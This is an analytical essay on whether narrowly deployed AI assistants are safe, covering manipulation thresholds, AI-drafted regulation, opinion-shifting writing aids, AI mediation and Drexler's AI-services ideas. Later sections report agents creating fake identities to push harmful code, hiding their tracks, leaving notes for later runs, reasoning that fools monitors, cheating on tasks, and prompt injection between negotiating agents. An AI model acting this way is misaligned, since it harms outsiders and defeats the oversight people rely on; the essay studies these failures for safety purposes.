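Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) sets "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if its manipulative abilities allow it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if the result is additional expected harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

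If a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse, tests of how well they work and an internal review before release. The review can consider whether another developer already offers a model with the same ability and weaker safeguards, since a new release would then add less risk. The company also recommends security against theft of the model, but does not consider very expensive measures justified, because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for still relying on the company's judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

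The tests behind this threshold do not cleanly separate manipulation from honest persuasion, which is the distinction that matters most for the mother's letter. In nine experiments with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques and, separately, how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments contribute to it too. The model could change both, and it manipulated when told to, but results differed between countries and between health, finance and public policy. A good score in one setting is therefore weak evidence about a campaign for classroom lamps in another.

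OpenAI instead stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It left the subject to its usage policies and misuse investigations, such as the one that led to the October bans.

Both companies direct these rules mainly at people who misuse a model. A city that promotes the device in good faith is not misusing the model, and a letter that omits six weeks of context falls far short of severe harm. So these rules would not stop an assistant from writing accurate, friendly letters promoting a lamp that slowly damages children's eyes.

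## Drafting policy and coordinating the parties

Even if every letter to parents is honest and most parents agree, the city can't put the air-disinfecting device in all its classrooms until someone writes rules for it and the schools, landlords and inspectors affected by the rules accept them. An assistant can do much of this work without changing anyone's mind, but that doesn't necessarily make it safer than persuasion. The effect of a persuasive conversation mostly fades within months, while a building code stays in force and puts the device in the classrooms of children whose parents never agreed to it.

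### The four parts of drafting

To add the device to its building code, the city needs a summary of the evidence, the text of the rule, a prediction of how people will respond, and a choice about whose interests count. Only the prediction and the choice require a detailed model of people.

| Part of the job | Example from the building code | Need to model people | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
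| Summarising evidence | What the tests found about viruses, ozone and eyes | Low | Compare it with the test reports |
| Writing rule text | Where in the room the ozone limit applies | Low | Compare it with the existing code and try it on real floor plans |
| Predicting responses | Whether caretakers will switch the device off because it hums | High | Try the rule in a few schools |
| Choosing whose interests count | Whether the limit should protect the average pupil or pupils with asthma | High, to choose well | No test settles it |

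Limiting an assistant to summaries and rule text doesn't make it a science-only AI, but the assistant could write both well without being able to predict what a particular landlord will do. Summaries of letters from the public are an exception, because the evidence there is people's opinions.

An assistant can use its predictions of how people will react to help the city or to work against it. If it expects caretakers to switch off a humming device, it can suggest a noise limit. It could also use that skill to word a rule so that landlords won't notice what it will cost them until it is law.

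Choosing whose interests count is a decision, even though it draws on predictions. An assistant might forecast very accurately that the council would set the limit for the average pupil, but the forecast wouldn't have the authority of a vote. A councillor who meets the mother of a boy with asthma may also vote in a way no one predicted.

### Governments that draft with AI

The US Department of Transportation, whose safety rules cover aircraft and gas pipelines, has one of the most ambitious plans. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from department records and interviews with six staff members, that the department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. The previous December, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for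 review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days, while complex rules can otherwise take months or years. He thought Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations. Three people said the presenter was not very worried about fabricated content because staff would correct it. By then the department had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published. It had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to correct drafts.

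Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, argues that the time staff have for review should limit how much an agency uses AI. If a lawyer needs 40 hours to review one draft carefully and Gemini can write a draft in 20 minutes, Gemini could produce 120 drafts in those 40 hours. The lawyer could review one carefully or spend 20 minutes on each. Ascher also warns against asking AI for work that takes as long to check as to do. A lawyer can confirm that a rule fits one court decision, but confirming that it fits every relevant decision means doing the research again.

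Public comments raise the same difficulty. US agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule, and there may be thousands. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports a rule, opposes it or is neutral. If a parent supported the lamp on condition that the eye tests ran for a full year, a count of supporters would include her but leave out her condition.

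Former officials told Lee that courts may overturn rules made with AI, because the law requires agencies to reason their way to a decision. A court mostly has to judge that reasoning from what the agency writes. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) cites Tara Aida's argument that courts may no longer be able to do this. Written answers to comments used to be decent evidence that an official had thought about them, but AI has made such answers easy to produce. Skerry wrote the memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking.

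It may also be hard to find out later where a clause came from. Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, so an official who hopes to have the lamp in schools before an election might get a convincing justification for it without meaning to ask for one. Ascher therefore wants reviewers to see the prompts along with the draft. But guidance from the US National Archives doesn't require agencies to preserve everything that their use of AI produces, according to *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026). A post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that courts would need to know how the model was trained, and that government purchasing rules make that hard to find out.

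The United Arab Emirates plans to use AI throughout lawmaking. In April 2025 it announced an office that would use AI to suggest regular updates to the law and issue legislation up to 70 percent faster, according to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea*. A white paper from the UAE Government (2026) describes a live digital copy of the country's whole regulatory system that would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society. Simulating those effects takes a far richer model of people than drafting the text does.

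Under the white paper, humans remain the decision-makers "at every critical point from data to decision". How much control this gives them will depend largely on which points officials regard as critical. Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, also said that authority must stay human (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). The system was still in development in January 2026, so it had no record of errors to examine. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* expects rules to change more often under the plan. That would help the country correct bad rules quickly but give people less time to examine each new one.

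### What a draft does to its editor

Both governments rely on people to review what AI writes. If the draft shapes what the reviewers think, their review is no longer an independent check on it.

In an early experiment on how AI writing assistants affect opinions, Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People whose assistant was biased towards one answer were twice as likely to argue for that answer as people who wrote without AI, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they believed it (Waldron 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*).

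In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how the influence works. They analysed 1,291 writing sessions on the same question and interviewed 19 other people while replaying what each had written. Many writers waited for a suggestion and considered whether they agreed with it, instead of working out what they thought. Their essays took up the assistant's topics, such as addiction and bullying when its suggestions were critical of social media. Writers often kept the assistant's framing when editing, and some who rejected a suggestion then argued against it, so it still set the subject. Yet writers felt in control because they could always change the text. One denied any influence, citing the suggestions they had rejected.

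The assistant in these sessions used an old model that the researchers had deliberately made one-sided. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary assistance from Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals and were then given an AI version to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed the AI version only 23 percent of the time, usually very little, and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases. Readers who didn't know which was which rated the writers 7.8 points out of 100 more confident and 4.5 points more extreme in the AI versions. Most writers had said they would not want to seem more extreme.

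In a second study, writers who had to acknowledge a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme edited no more than the others. Telling the AI to preserve the writer's position did not reliably reduce the effect. When a model trained to detect this distortion chose among several AI-written versions, the effect was smaller, but people liked the result less.

Regulators know far more about their subject than these volunteers did, which may help. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. On average they changed the AI abstracts less, mainly because these were easier to read, but those with doctorates changed them substantially more. But in *PolicyPad* (2025), experts drafting policies for AI behavior accepted every policy suggestion the system made. One said that even an imperfect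 suggestion gave the group ideas for others. This is a sensible way to use a draft, though it also lets the draft determine which ideas come up.

### How an AI mediator builds agreement

Once the city has a draft, the school board, the teachers' union, the parents and the landlords of some of the buildings must agree on a version. An assistant could carry proposals between them or write a statement they can all accept.

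The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, and a language model writes several statements that the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each member would rank the statements, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to revise it. More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided.

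The model that predicts the rankings is clearly a human model. A group of five could rank the statements themselves instead of using it, but a city with thousands of parents probably couldn't, at least not for every revision.

A mediator's instructions can also affect the result in ways participants don't see. In an experiment in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), an AI drafts a policy and revises it in light of representatives' opinions. Under its instructions, the AI must not manipulate or deceive anyone, and it must make real changes, usually moving at least one priority by ten percentage points unless people clearly favour the current policy. This keeps the AI from ignoring the representatives, but it would tend to overshoot if their opinions justified a change of three points. The AI also has to judge what counts as clearly favouring the current policy.

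The parties might instead each send an AI agent to negotiate for them. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for such agents, and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between them. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, much as warm human negotiators might. But some agents used prompt injection, slipping text into a message to make the other side's AI follow new instructions. An agent that knows the most a city is willing to pay could be tricked into revealing that figure without any human noticing.

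### What the mediator knows

A mediator that talks to every party in confidence learns things that none of them knows about the others. Suppose the device costs $1,000 per classroom, and a landlord and the city have to split the cost. The landlord privately tells the assistant it would pay up to $900, and the city privately says it would pay up to $700. The assistant can then propose any split in which the landlord pays between $300 and $900, and both will accept. Across 10,000 classrooms, the assistant decides how much of $6 million each side keeps. It can do this without lying, and neither side can tell that a better offer was available.

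Human mediators have this power too, but each handles only a few disputes at a time and would find it hard to favour landlords slightly in every city in the country. An assistant that thousands of cities use could do so unintentionally, because of a small bias in its training. The same company's assistant might also be advising the landlord. If developers let it carry information between the two conversations, it could use what it learns as a mediator to advise the landlord, or use what the landlord tells it when mediating.

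The city could use a published formula instead of leaving the choice to the assistant. A simple program could collect both limits, subtract the cost from their total, and divide the difference equally. The limits add up to $1,600, which is $600 more than the cost, so each side would pay $300 less than its limit. The landlord would pay $600 and the city $400. This requires no model of people, and anyone can check the arithmetic afterwards. But it rewards bluffing. If the landlord claimed a limit of $600, it would pay only $450. An assistant that models people well might detect the bluff, but then the parties would have to trust its judgement of who was lying.

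### Doing a task and governing

A public dispute over whether people should hand such choices to AI began in November 2026. Mills's Axios article, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026), covered a debate over whether humans should willingly step aside. Some people at Anthropic reportedly believe that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, argued against a "handover" of society, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against losing "agency and control".

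Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. According to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI* (Constantin, 2026), he also accused rival chief executives of relying on slogans, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Axios stood by its report.

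Amodei's distinction works well for the car, because the passenger chooses the destination and can see whether the car gets there, and the car has to obey traffic laws that other people wrote. It works less well for drafting a building code, which is a task for the assistant but produces rules that govern everyone who owns or uses a building. Whether the assistant does some of the governing depends on how much the council has settled before drafting starts. If the council asks only for a sensible code, the assistant will do some of it. If the council has already decided that the ozone limit must protect pupils with asthma, that schools have five years to comply and that the city will pay, the assistant's task is to put those decisions into legal language.

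Wang and Altman's insistence on keeping people in charge doesn't settle the matter either, since the council votes on the code in both cases. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, made a related objection to the Transportation Department's plan. He thought it would have AI make decisions rather than only support them, even though officials would still sign the rules.

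A defender of AI drafting could answer that elected councils have always left details to engineers and lawyers, and that few people think a building-code committee threatens democracy. The comparison is good but incomplete, because a council can ask the engineer who chose a limit to explain it and dismiss the engineer if the reasons are bad. An assistant can also give a reason when asked, but that reason may have had nothing to do with why the limit is in the draft.

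### Where the building code gets decided

Suppose the council asks its assistant for a code with "a safe ozone limit". The assistant summarises the test results accurately, which involves no policy decision. It then has to choose a number, and no level of ozone is equally safe for everyone. It picks a limit that is safe for 95 percent of pupils, which leaves 5,000 unprotected in a city with 100,000 schoolchildren. A stricter limit that is safe for 99 percent would leave 1,000 unprotected but make each device more expensive. Choosing between these limits is a policy decision, even though the resulting text looks technical. When the council votes months later, it may never learn that the assistant made this choice.

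The assistant's predictions can lead to more decisions of this kind. For example, it predicts that small schools will oppose the code, so it exempts schools with fewer than 100 pupils. Children in those schools don't get cleaner air, but the code is more likely to pass, which is what an assistant rewarded for getting projects approved would have learned to aim for.

Some drafting decisions are omissions, which a reader can't see in the text. If the lamp slowly damages eyesight, a clause that ends the requirement after two years unless pupils' eye tests come back normal could spare many children, but a councillor who reads a draft without that clause will see nothing wrong with it.

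The council could have the assistant leave these choices blank and list the options, with the drawbacks of each and who would bear them. Councillors could also fill in the blanks themselves before seeing a full draft. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that this would not stop them from preferring the assistant's version later, since the writers in that study had also written down their own views first. But councillors would have their own answers to compare with the draft. A harder problem is that the assistant would still choose which questions to leave blank and which options to list.

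Comparing several drafts would help with that. Ascher recommends asking a model the same question more than once, because differences between its answers can reveal uncertainty. If one draft exempts small schools and another doesn't, the council has found a question it forgot to answer. The method fails when all the drafts make the same choice. When Röttger and colleagues tested three models, they never found two that significantly distorted a writer's image in opposite directions, so using another company's assistant may not add much variety. The council would probably learn more from asking the head of a small school to write one of the drafts.

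## Whether a narrow role makes a general assistant safer

Even with a head teacher's draft to compare, the city will probably have an assistant write most of the letters, summaries and clauses. But the city can still choose how broad the assistant's role is. It could let the assistant decide how to get the air-disinfecting device into schools, or it could have the assistant answer parents' questions for one month, with access only to the test results and an outbox that city staff check. A defender of the arrangement would say that an assistant with the narrower role has little opportunity to do harm, however well it models people.

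### The case for a narrow role

The defence has five premises:

1. Deployment work takes only ordinary human skill, so the city can use a weaker model than the best available.
2. The city can limit the assistant's topic, working time, memory and access.
3. People approve each step before it takes effect.
4. People can reverse the mistakes they miss.
5. Several assistants with limited jobs do not add up to one agent with one aim.

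If all five are true, adding an assistant to a science-only AI creates little danger, because the assistant never gains enough influence over people to help cause a catastrophe.

The persuasion experiments support the premise about ordinary skill, since even a small model became very persuasive once a second model picked its replies. So the city doesn't need the best model, but choosing a small one does little to limit the assistant's influence.

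Whether people can reverse a mistake depends on when they find it. The council can delete a clause before the vote, and a caretaker can take a lamp down in an afternoon. But nobody can undo three years of damage to a child's eyes, and the device may be in every classroom by the time doctors notice.

### Drexler's specialists and services

The premise that limited systems need not form a single agent comes largely from Eric Drexler. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), he looked for a way to use AI systems far more intelligent than people before anyone knew how to make them safe.

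His plan starts with an AI that can write other AI programs. People ask it for the smallest program that can still learn any subject, meaning the one with the minimum description length (MDL). Knowledge takes up space, so this program contains very little of it. For example, it has no vocabulary and can't work one out, because the words of a language like Chinese can't be deduced from logic or physics. People then teach separate copies one subject each and control everything that goes in. Each copy can start every task from the same saved state, so it remembers nothing from earlier tasks. People then link these specialists into a system that can do more than any of them alone.

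In Drexler's main example, an engineering system, one specialist talks and sketches with the user, another turns the conversation into a physical specification, and others generate and test designs. This resembles a science-only AI with an assistant in front of it, except that the specialist that talks to the user is also narrow. It knows one field of engineering and the user's language and preferences. It also deals only with someone who already wants a design, so it never has to persuade a reluctant parent. Drexler warned that people could still build a risky system out of safe specialists, a point Spera's theorem later stated mathematically.

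In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied similar thinking to AI as a whole. He expects AI development to lead to "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that perform tasks for people, including developing new services. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could. But even if each service were a rational agent with its own goal, the collection need not pursue a single goal, because services can compete with and criticise each other. In the city, one assistant might answer letters while a second looks for omissions in the answers and reports them to staff. If the first tried to get the lamp adopted whatever the consequences, the second would not help it.

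Drexler also argues that an AI can optimise its advice without optimising the chance that people accept it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that design A would prevent 1,000 infections a year and has a 50 percent chance of adoption. Design B would prevent 700, but it looks more familiar and has a 90 percent chance. An AI that maximises the expected number of infections prevented will recommend B, which scores 630 (0.9 × 700) against 500 for A (0.5 × 1,000). Knowing what the council likes therefore helps this AI improve its score. An AI that scores each design as if the city had already adopted it will recommend A, and knowing the council's tastes would not improve its score.

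This is a good way to keep a science-only AI, or an assistant that only explains options, from manipulating anyone. It can't help with persuasion, because a persuader's job is to raise the 50 percent. Drexler himself expects that competition may favour systems whose messages appeal to people in perverse ways. He also thinks AI services bring many risks, such as giving more power to bad actors. He thinks researchers need to study what would keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

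### Ngo's objections

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo talked with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He found it plausible that AI services would replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single system could do them all. But he thought powerful services would be hard to make safe individually, while weak ones would be hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

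One reason is that many jobs don't divide neatly. Ngo had to keep his whole impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while writing about them, and the impression kept changing as he wrote. The city would have similar trouble dividing its work. A good answer to a mother's question about ozone may depend on what the council promised a landlord last week, and the city will contradict itself if the assistant that writes to parents doesn't know about the promise. But an assistant that reads everything no longer has a very narrow role.

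Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental abilities for very different tasks, so one system with all those abilities may be more efficient than many systems that each have a few. The market so far fits his argument, since the leading developers sell general models that can answer a parent's question, draft a contract clause and prove a theorem.

His objection about human control matters most for the premise that people approve each step. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's advice, the company has no reason to keep one, and a set of narrow systems may merge into one that makes decisions and pursues something like shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Likewise, a city clerk who has approved 500 letters in a row without changing a word will start to look like an unnecessary expense.

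Someone also has to divide the work among the services. Ngo thought that an AI which did this well would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow long-term plans, so it could use the other services to pursue its own goals. This concern applies more to a superintelligent system than to a city council's project, where staff can assign the jobs themselves. For a project of that size, the premise that limited assistants don't form one agent seems sound as long as people assign the work.

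### What a narrow role leaves in place

In a later post, Drexler described "open agencies", in which some AI models propose plans, others criticise them, and others carry out small steps with budgets and deadlines, while people guide the work throughout. An open agency is a set of roles, and a model with almost any abilities could fill any of them, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The specialists he described in 2015 were safe partly because they lacked knowledge, but the models in an open agency might not have that limitation.

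A general assistant that only answers questions about ozone keeps everything it has learned about guilt, flattery and what tired parents skip over. Unlike a science-only AI, it still knows enough about people to plan a manipulation, so the city has to rely on its good behaviour or on barriers around it.

Those barriers work better for some limits than for others.

| Limit | What can enforce it | What the assistant could still do |
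|---|---|---|
| Working time | Software that ends the session | Write a misleading letter, which takes seconds |
| Memory | A fresh copy of the model for each task | Leave notes where a later copy will find them |
| Access | Software that withholds accounts, money and the open internet | Influence people through the letters it has to write |
| Topic | Instructions, or a second model that screens messages | Manipulate people about the permitted topic |

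Ordinary software can enforce the limits on time, memory and access even if the assistant is badly misaligned. But the city has to let the assistant answer parents' letters, and the harm it could do through its replies depends on how it behaves and how well people check it.

### A contribution that nobody asked for

An incident in July 2026 shows how a general model can turn to persuasion during a technical task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests advanced AI models, had asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models, an agent took action against real people and organisations unconnected to the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

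In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add harmful code to a real open-source project, where the code is public and outsiders can propose changes, but a maintainer must approve them. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

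This failure happened during deployment work. The agent had written code and needed a maintainer to adopt it, so it used what it knew about people, including that a request looks more reasonable when several others seem to support it. Nobody had told it to persuade anyone. A science-only AI might have written the same code, but it would not have known how to persuade a maintainer.

AISI had made the incident easier by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' misuse filters, which it did to measure the most the models could do. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others it behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed. No one had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. An assistant with access only to the city's outbox could not have opened fake accounts, so the incident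 is a good argument for strict limits on access.

It also shows why limits on memory depend on limits on access. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Although each run started afresh, agents could still use what earlier ones had stored on the internet.

The maintainer's refusal supports the premise that people can approve each step. But the fake accounts targeted that approval by giving the maintainer false reasons to say yes. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. Someone who reviews code from strangers also has more reason to be suspicious than a city clerk who checks letters from an assistant the city chose.

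### Knowing better and doing it anyway

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident to find out why it happened. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers paused the replay just before the agent submitted the harmful code, then added facts to its summary, each indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. They then let the agent continue while another AI simulated everything the agent would have encountered online. Separately, they asked the agent directly whether the attack would be harmful.

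With about four added facts, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every replay, even with 16 added facts. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm someone. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

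Interviewing an assistant is therefore a poor way for a city to test how it will behave. The assistant might correctly explain why leaving the sore eyes out of a letter would mislead a mother, and then leave them out when the campaign is going badly. Järviniemi and colleagues studied only cybersecurity exercises and do not claim that their findings extend to other work, so nobody knows how likely such behavior is.

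They also found that Mythos 5 often came up with reasons to believe its actions were permitted. For example, it argued that a fair exercise must have a solution, so the route it had found must be part of the exercise. It also took the maintainer's public mention of AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character, although many real programmers use such tools. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like these, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured whatever conclusions let a model finish its task.

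Such reasoning can mislead a monitor, another AI that reads an agent's reasoning to look for bad intentions. Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed similar behaviour by Mythos 5 in a different incident, because the reasoning made the attack sound acceptable. An assistant that had convinced itself that six weeks of eye tests were plenty would leave reasoning that looked just as innocent.

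### Weaker models and newer ones

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated exercises that offered the same temptation. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
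|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never got as far as delivering the code, mostly because it ran into obstacles such as opening an account. Its failure therefore gives less support than it seems to for the premise that a weaker model is safer. A city removes such obstacles when it gives an assistant an official address and a list of parents. A weak model that has behaved well because it kept getting stuck may behave worse in a job that comes with access.

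The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, and they usually stopped for the right reason. The researchers can't tell whether these models have better values or are better at recognising a test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra is even harder to judge, because in 89 percent of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

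Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5's conduct in the UK AISI test "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected and that the safeguards it applies to generally released models were off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether newer models improved because of better training or because they notice they are being tested.

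A search of transcripts suggests that incidents this serious are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from tests and training, and found no further case as severe. This is reassuring about break-ins, but the company began by looking for signs of internet access, so the search would not have found an assistant that left an awkward fact out of a letter.

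### How often agents cheat on ordinary work

Milder misconduct is much more common. The AI security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and publishes the results for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

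The test covers 25 scenarios. Faisal gives the cheating rates for the best and worst models, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a report in Ukrainian, adds those for the Claude models and Grok. The last column shows the chance that an assistant would get through 50 tasks without cheating, assuming the tasks are independent and it cheats at the same rate on each.

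| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Chance of 50 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | 2% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% | Almost none |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | Almost none |

A city's rates could be quite different, since its work may offer fewer chances to cheat than the scenarios Gray Swan wrote to detect cheating. Still, the highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model matters a lot. The results are also evidence against picking a weaker model for safety. Several models with downloadable weights were among the worst, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, was the worst.

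Good behaviour on one test doesn't guarantee it on another. Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code in UK AISI's simulated exercises, but it cheated in about 1 in 24 of Gray Swan's runs. All five models that AISI examined for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests took forbidden shortcuts, as The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports. When asked afterwards, they called this wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

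### Whether alignment training carries over

Developers train assistants to be honest and careful in a limited range of situations and hope that the training carries over to others. An assistant in a narrow role is safe only if its training carries over to that role, including when parents are angry and a deadline is close.

The replays suggest that the training carries over unevenly. Mythos 5 usually answered direct questions about the attack correctly, so its training had apparently worked for questions, but it worked much less well in the middle of a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, since they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training. If they are right, a city should trust an assistant more with single letters than with a months-long campaign.

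Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can also make it misbehave in others. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Training GPT-4o on insecure code had a similar effect. So a company that rewards its assistant for every approved project might teach it broader misbehaviour as well as sales tricks, even if it only uses the assistant to write letters about lamps.

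The city can learn more from a rehearsal than from an interview. Its staff could have the assistant run an imaginary campaign, with a stubborn landlord and an unwelcome test result, and then read what it sent. If it left out the bad result, they should count that against it even if its notes called the campaign a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend this rule to everyone who tests models, because models sometimes believe they are in a simulation when they aren't. OpenAI found signs of such a belief in 0.76 percent of one model's internal working sessions. Passing the rehearsal is weaker evidence than failing it, since the assistant may have recognised it as a test.

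### Which jobs the defence covers

The defence is strongest for summarising test results and for drafting rules whose main choices the council has already made. Staff can check both against documents that the assistant didn't write, and they can correct a mistake before it affects anyone. Limits on time, memory and access barely hinder this work, because the assistant doesn't need to contact the public. The added danger seems small with one of the better-behaved models.

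Answering parents is harder to make safe. Staff can check each claim, and the assistant can start afresh with every letter, but someone who reads only the letter won't notice what it leaves out. A second assistant could compare every letter with the full test results and flag what is missing, as Drexler's services would. This check works best if the second assistant comes from a different developer and nobody rewards it for getting the device adopted. Even then, both assistants may overlook the same things.

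The defence applies least well to long campaigns and confidential negotiations. They require memory and a view of the whole project, and their success depends on other people agreeing. They also often run into obstacles, which are what led Mythos 5 to resort to fake accounts. No model has a record that justifies leaving it to do such work with only occasional checks. The city could still use an assistant to prepare its negotiators, who would then decide what to say.

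### Building a narrow adoption system

A city that doesn't want to rely on an adoption system's behaviour would need one that lacks a detailed model of humans. *Deep Ignorance* showed that developers can filter a dangerous subject out of training text, but that subject was only a small part of biology. Nearly all writing involves people, so filtering out human psychology would leave very little text to learn from.

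Drexler's 2015 plan avoids this problem by starting with an empty learner and adding only what the job requires. A specialist could learn the vocabulary of lamps, ozone and building codes without reading a novel. But the plan assumes an AI that can produce such a learner, and nobody has shown one. Drexler also admitted that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge what a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world, which parents' letters are full of. By 2019 he was arguing that broad knowledge is compatible with safe, focused work. His example was translation, where a system that knows more about the world makes fewer mistakes.

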